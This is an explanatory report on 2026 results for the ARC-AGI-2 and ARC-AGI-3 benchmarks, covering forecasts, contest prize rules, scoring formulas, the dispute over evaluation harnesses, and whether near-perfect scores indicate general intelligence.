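Forecasters in 2026 mostly disagreed about how far above 85% the scores would go, and how soon. Metaculus's estimate for the year's top ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 91.4% to 96.5%. Its 24% forecast from the year before was for the offline contest, so the estimates are not directly comparable, but forecasters clearly no longer expected the puzzles to remain unsolved.

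The short-term forecasts were more cautious. Just before Google announced Deep Think's score of 84.6% in February, traders on Manifold put the chance that an AI system would score 90% before April 2026 at about 5%. No commercial model's verified score reached 90% in time. Deep Think held the lead among these models until late April, when GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%. The traders were therefore right on the verified scores, but Google's announcement had brought the record within six points of 90% two months before the deadline.

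Such a bet could also resolve differently depending on whether it counts developers' own results on public tasks or only verified scores. Imbue and Confluence Labs reported scores well above 90% on those tasks.

Manifold's traders gave roughly even odds that someone would claim the contest's Grand Prize before 2027. This was much harder than getting a high score with a commercial model, because the winning program would have to run offline. In January 2026 the best offline program was still NVARC's, 61 points short of the threshold. To close that gap in time, offline programs would have to gain more in one year than they had since ARC-AGI-2 came out.

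### The 2026 contest

The contest opened on 25 March 2026 and closed to new entries on 2 November. On 4 December the Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with NVARC's 24% the year before, and Tufa Labs came second, as Faisal reports. The Foundation had said in March that this would be the last official Kaggle contest to use ARC-AGI-2.

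Press reports connect the Grand Prize with the 85% score. Faisal writes that passing the threshold unlocks it, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) says that Chen won it after scoring 91.25%. The contest's rules are different, and they changed during the year:

| | Rules in March 2026 | Rules in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores | $500,000 for the top five, with $425,000 for first place as the grand prize | $275,000 for the top eight, with $75,000 for first place |
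| Grand Prize for the best written account of a solution | none | $275,000 |
| Bonus for reaching 85% | $200,000 | $150,000 |

Under the June rules, judges rate each written account from 0 to 5 on six criteria and give the Grand Prize to the one with the highest average. ARC Prize lists the 85% score only as the condition for the separate bonus. Under those rules, the bonus goes to the first eligible solution, but Faisal says the four teams shared it.

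Chen's total winnings suggest that EconoTimes is right about the winner, but under the June rules the prize would have been for the written account, not the score. Faisal puts the total at roughly $450,000, including prizes from the ARC-AGI-3 contest and for papers. First place and a quarter of the bonus would come to only $112,500. Adding the $275,000 Grand Prize would bring Chen's ARC-AGI-2 winnings to $387,500, which leaves a plausible amount for the other prizes. Either way, an offline program had passed 85% and the Foundation had awarded the Grand Prize before 2027. Manifold's traders had given even odds that this would happen.

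Neither press report explains how Chen's program works. Contest entries run offline, so any language model it used had to run on the contest's own machines. Faisal attributes the year's progress in general to test-time adaptation, which NVARC had also used, and to symbolic reasoning, in which a program works with explicit rules.

Chen's method matters because Chollet, Knoop and their coauthors had expected engineering to close the accuracy gap but thought the efficiency gap would require new ideas. Chen closed both gaps at once, at least by the contest's standards. Every winning team had to publish its code, so other researchers can test whether Chen's improvement came from a new idea or from better versions of the methods that won in 2025.

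## ARC-AGI-3: from below 1% to nearly 100% in 2026

### A game without instructions

With ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation moved from puzzles with solved examples to games without them. An agent, meaning a model that chooses one action after another, receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 possible colors and a list of the actions the game allows, which can include up to five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The prompt describes the task as a game to be won, but doesn't specify what counts as winning, what the keys do or which cells form an object.

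The agent has to find this out by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game, tu93, as maze-like, with guards and moving patrols. The agent presses a key, receives a new grid and compares it with the old one. If the same patch of cells shifts each time, that patch is probably the character it controls. It then has to learn where it can walk, what happens when it meets a guard and how the patrols move. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help.

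Each game has several levels. The first is a deliberately easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". After the tutorial, random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The Foundation made the public games easier and gave the hidden ones mostly different mechanics, so that practice on the public set would help less than it had with ARC-AGI-2. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them had finished. A total of 486 people took part, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

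### How the scoring works

An agent can't get a high score just by finishing. The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent used compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* gives the formula as

S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the agent's number of actions. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 0.5², or 25%. Squaring makes wasted moves expensive. (As printed, the formula squares the cap as well, which would allow 132% on a level, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.)

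Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. An agent that finishes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as a human, scores 25% on each and (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 15, or 10%, for the game. A perfectly efficient agent that stopped there would score 6/15, or 40%. The overall score is the average over all games. The Foundation ends a run when the agent has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, mainly to limit costs.

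The Foundation changed two of these rules in April 2026. It changed the baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median of the players who finished the level. Suppose five people finish in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 45 actions. An agent that takes 40 would have scored (15/40)², or 14%, under the old rule and scores (20/40)², or 25%, under the new one. The Foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so an agent can make up for a slightly slow level with a fast one and total nearly 100% without matching the baseline on every level.

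As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% listed for humans is higher than a typical person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48%. The median player on a level gets full marks for it, but people who give up partway earn nothing for the later levels, which count most toward the score.

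### What people expected

The Foundation thought AI needed knowledge of the subject and machine-checkable answers for reliable automation, and an unfamiliar game with no stated goal provides neither. In the launch paper, Chollet and his colleagues at the Foundation wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to make major innovations were "still well outside our reach". ARC Prize said after the fact that they had also hypothesized that a gap in action efficiency would remain between people and AI, because even an AI system that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person.

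Traders on Manifold were less sure that the benchmark would last. In June 2026 they gave a 52% chance that a verified score would reach 50% before 2027. The record at about that time was 1.5%, so the score had to rise more than thirtyfold in seven months, and it did so in about three.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The table gives verified scores on the semi-private games. Until the summer, the Foundation had only one official way to run a model. It now calls its common setup the Standard harness. Since September it has also reported scores from a Provider Adapter harness, which uses a company's own features for managing a model's memory.

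| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

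The March scores were very low, even for such a strict formula. An agent that finished only the tutorial level of each five-level game, and took twice as many actions as people do, would score 1.7%. Opus 4.6 scored less than a third of that, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored even lower.

To find out why, the Foundation examined the next two leading models. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's staff wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, then had AI coding tools compare the models' recorded reasoning with it, step by step, to find where they went wrong. OpenAI studied its own GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way and found that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress. OpenAI attributed this partly to the test setup, which later became the main subject of dispute about the benchmark.

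The setup had already changed once. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a new prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes from one move to the next. The 0.5% and 1.5% scores are therefore not strictly comparable, though both are close to zero.

Claude Opus 5 was the first model to make substantial progress under the official conditions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten. Anthropic did not explain the jump. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. If Anthropic trained the model on similar games, the score would be weaker evidence of general ability, although the hidden games differ from the public ones by design.

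Six weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Scores again rose quickly once they passed 10%, as argued in 2025, but this pattern would have given very little warning, since no verified score had passed 10% before Opus 5.

GPT-6 Astra's results also disproved the Foundation's hypothesis about efficiency. In a Provider Adapter run at maximum reasoning effort, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model either fails to understand a game or understands it and plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept very compact notes, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded its position, that it was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced.

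This efficiency is only in moves. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can consider a hundred possible moves before it makes one. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the Foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

Most models from outside the leading three companies still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of each model's best scores, lists DeepSeek's October model at 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% and 2.6%. Some of this gap may come from the harness, but the gap also suggests that skill at ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles carries over poorly to ARC-AGI-3's games.

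### The harness dispute

OpenAI published its objection on 29 July, five days after Opus 5 took the record. It had found two problems with the way the Foundation's software ran GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. The model writes private reasoning before each action, and the harness discarded this reasoning afterward. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.
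2. When the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 grids. In a long game it lost the early moves from which it had learned the rules.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material that the harness would have deleted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it generated one-sixth as much text. The 38.3% can't be compared with Opus 5's 30.2%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* does, because Opus 5 earned its score on the harder semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on those games was 7.8%, compared with 13.3% on the public ones.

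The Foundation argues that a single minimal harness treats every company's model alike, and that a future general intelligence shouldn't need outside help with a new task. The launch paper also warned that people can put their own intelligence into a harness, for example by writing in strategies for the games. In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are open to all of a company's customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if the Foundation reported the settings and costs clearly.

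The Foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

These results mostly support OpenAI. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters, and even the worst run scored 34 points higher than the best Standard run. Oddly, Astra's Standard runs went better with no private reasoning than with a little, which also supports OpenAI. A likely explanation is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

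The adapter is also closer to the human test, since the people in the study could remember what they had been thinking. The Standard harness measures a narrower but real skill: how well a model plays when it has to decide what to write down for itself. Which company is ahead now depends on the harness. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% there and 100% with its adapter.

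### Harnesses built for the games

Other developers went much further than OpenAI's two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents Schema, a system that has the model write the rules of a game as a computer program. Schema checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, has the model fix any mistakes, and plans moves inside the program before making them. This is a refinement loop like those that worked on ARC-AGI-2. A game comes with no solved examples, but every move produces one by showing what a certain action does to a certain grid.

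Schema's developers measured its score on the public games at 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a game scored below 80%, they reran it with a second model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raises the score somewhat. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar score for a general-purpose harness that developers already use for other work.

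These scores show that mid-2026 models could read the grids and reason about the games well enough to win when given a good way to organize what they had seen. They are much weaker evidence about how models would do on new games. To demonstrate the problem, the Foundation published a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human moves. It had also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness.

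The offline contest suggests that success with such harnesses can transfer to unseen games, although the Foundation concluded that it doesn't. Tufa Labs won the contest by scoring 72.56% on private games that its developers had never seen. Its June entry, which won a milestone prize from ARC Prize, was a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python code, much as the Duke harness did. Tufa Labs had also won the preview contest of summer 2025, which had only three hidden games, with 12.58%. For that contest, it trained a network to predict which actions would change the picture.

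Nobody won the contest's $700,000 grand prize, which required a score of 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that score on the semi-private games, but it couldn't enter because the contest, as with ARC-AGI-2, excludes models that run on their owners' servers.

### Whether a near-perfect score means general intelligence

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning its score leaves almost no room for improvement. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the company then declared, based on that result, that the AGI era had arrived. The Foundation called Astra a step change in what leading models can do, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for such a claim was lacking.

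The Foundation's main reason is that the games are closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, every level has a definite goal, and the whole world fits on a small grid. A person starting a new job, by contrast, faces changing conditions and goals that nobody has fully defined. The Foundation had already said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove general intelligence.

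A second reason, the Foundation's belief that a general intelligence should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 on the Standard harness, is less convincing. The best score there is still 81.2%, but a person who forgot their own reasoning after every move might well fail too, so this shortfall is weak evidence that a model isn't general.

TNW is more skeptical of Astra's score, arguing that it belongs to an assembled system while OpenAI sells a model. It is right that many reports, including TNW's own earlier ones, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. But the article's headline overstates the point. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of memory feature in OpenAI's July test and scored only 38.3% on easier games, so most of the improvement since then came from the model. The adapter also contains no knowledge of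 the games.

TNW also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who accuse AI companies of rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. The concern is fair for some other numbers in OpenAI's announcement, several of which changed after publication. It matters little for ARC-AGI-3, because the Foundation ran the tests itself and published all six adapter scores, the lowest being 96.7%.

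Results on other kinds of work are better evidence against the larger claim. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, Astra scored no higher than the model it replaced. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The Foundation's definition of general intelligence covers any skill a person can acquire, so a model doesn't meet it if it learns unfamiliar games faster than most people but can't yet do an ordinary research job to a professional standard.

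The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. In September the Foundation was also considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. It attributes the year's major mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 measures, such as planning and exploration, applied to problems that people had already stated precisely.

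A test of invention could violate the principle that ordinary people can solve every task. If most people can't produce the inventions that ARC-AGI-4 requires, a low score would no longer be evidence that AI lacks an ability people have. To keep that evidence, the Foundation would need to find small inventions that members of the public can produce in a few minutes but leading models can't.
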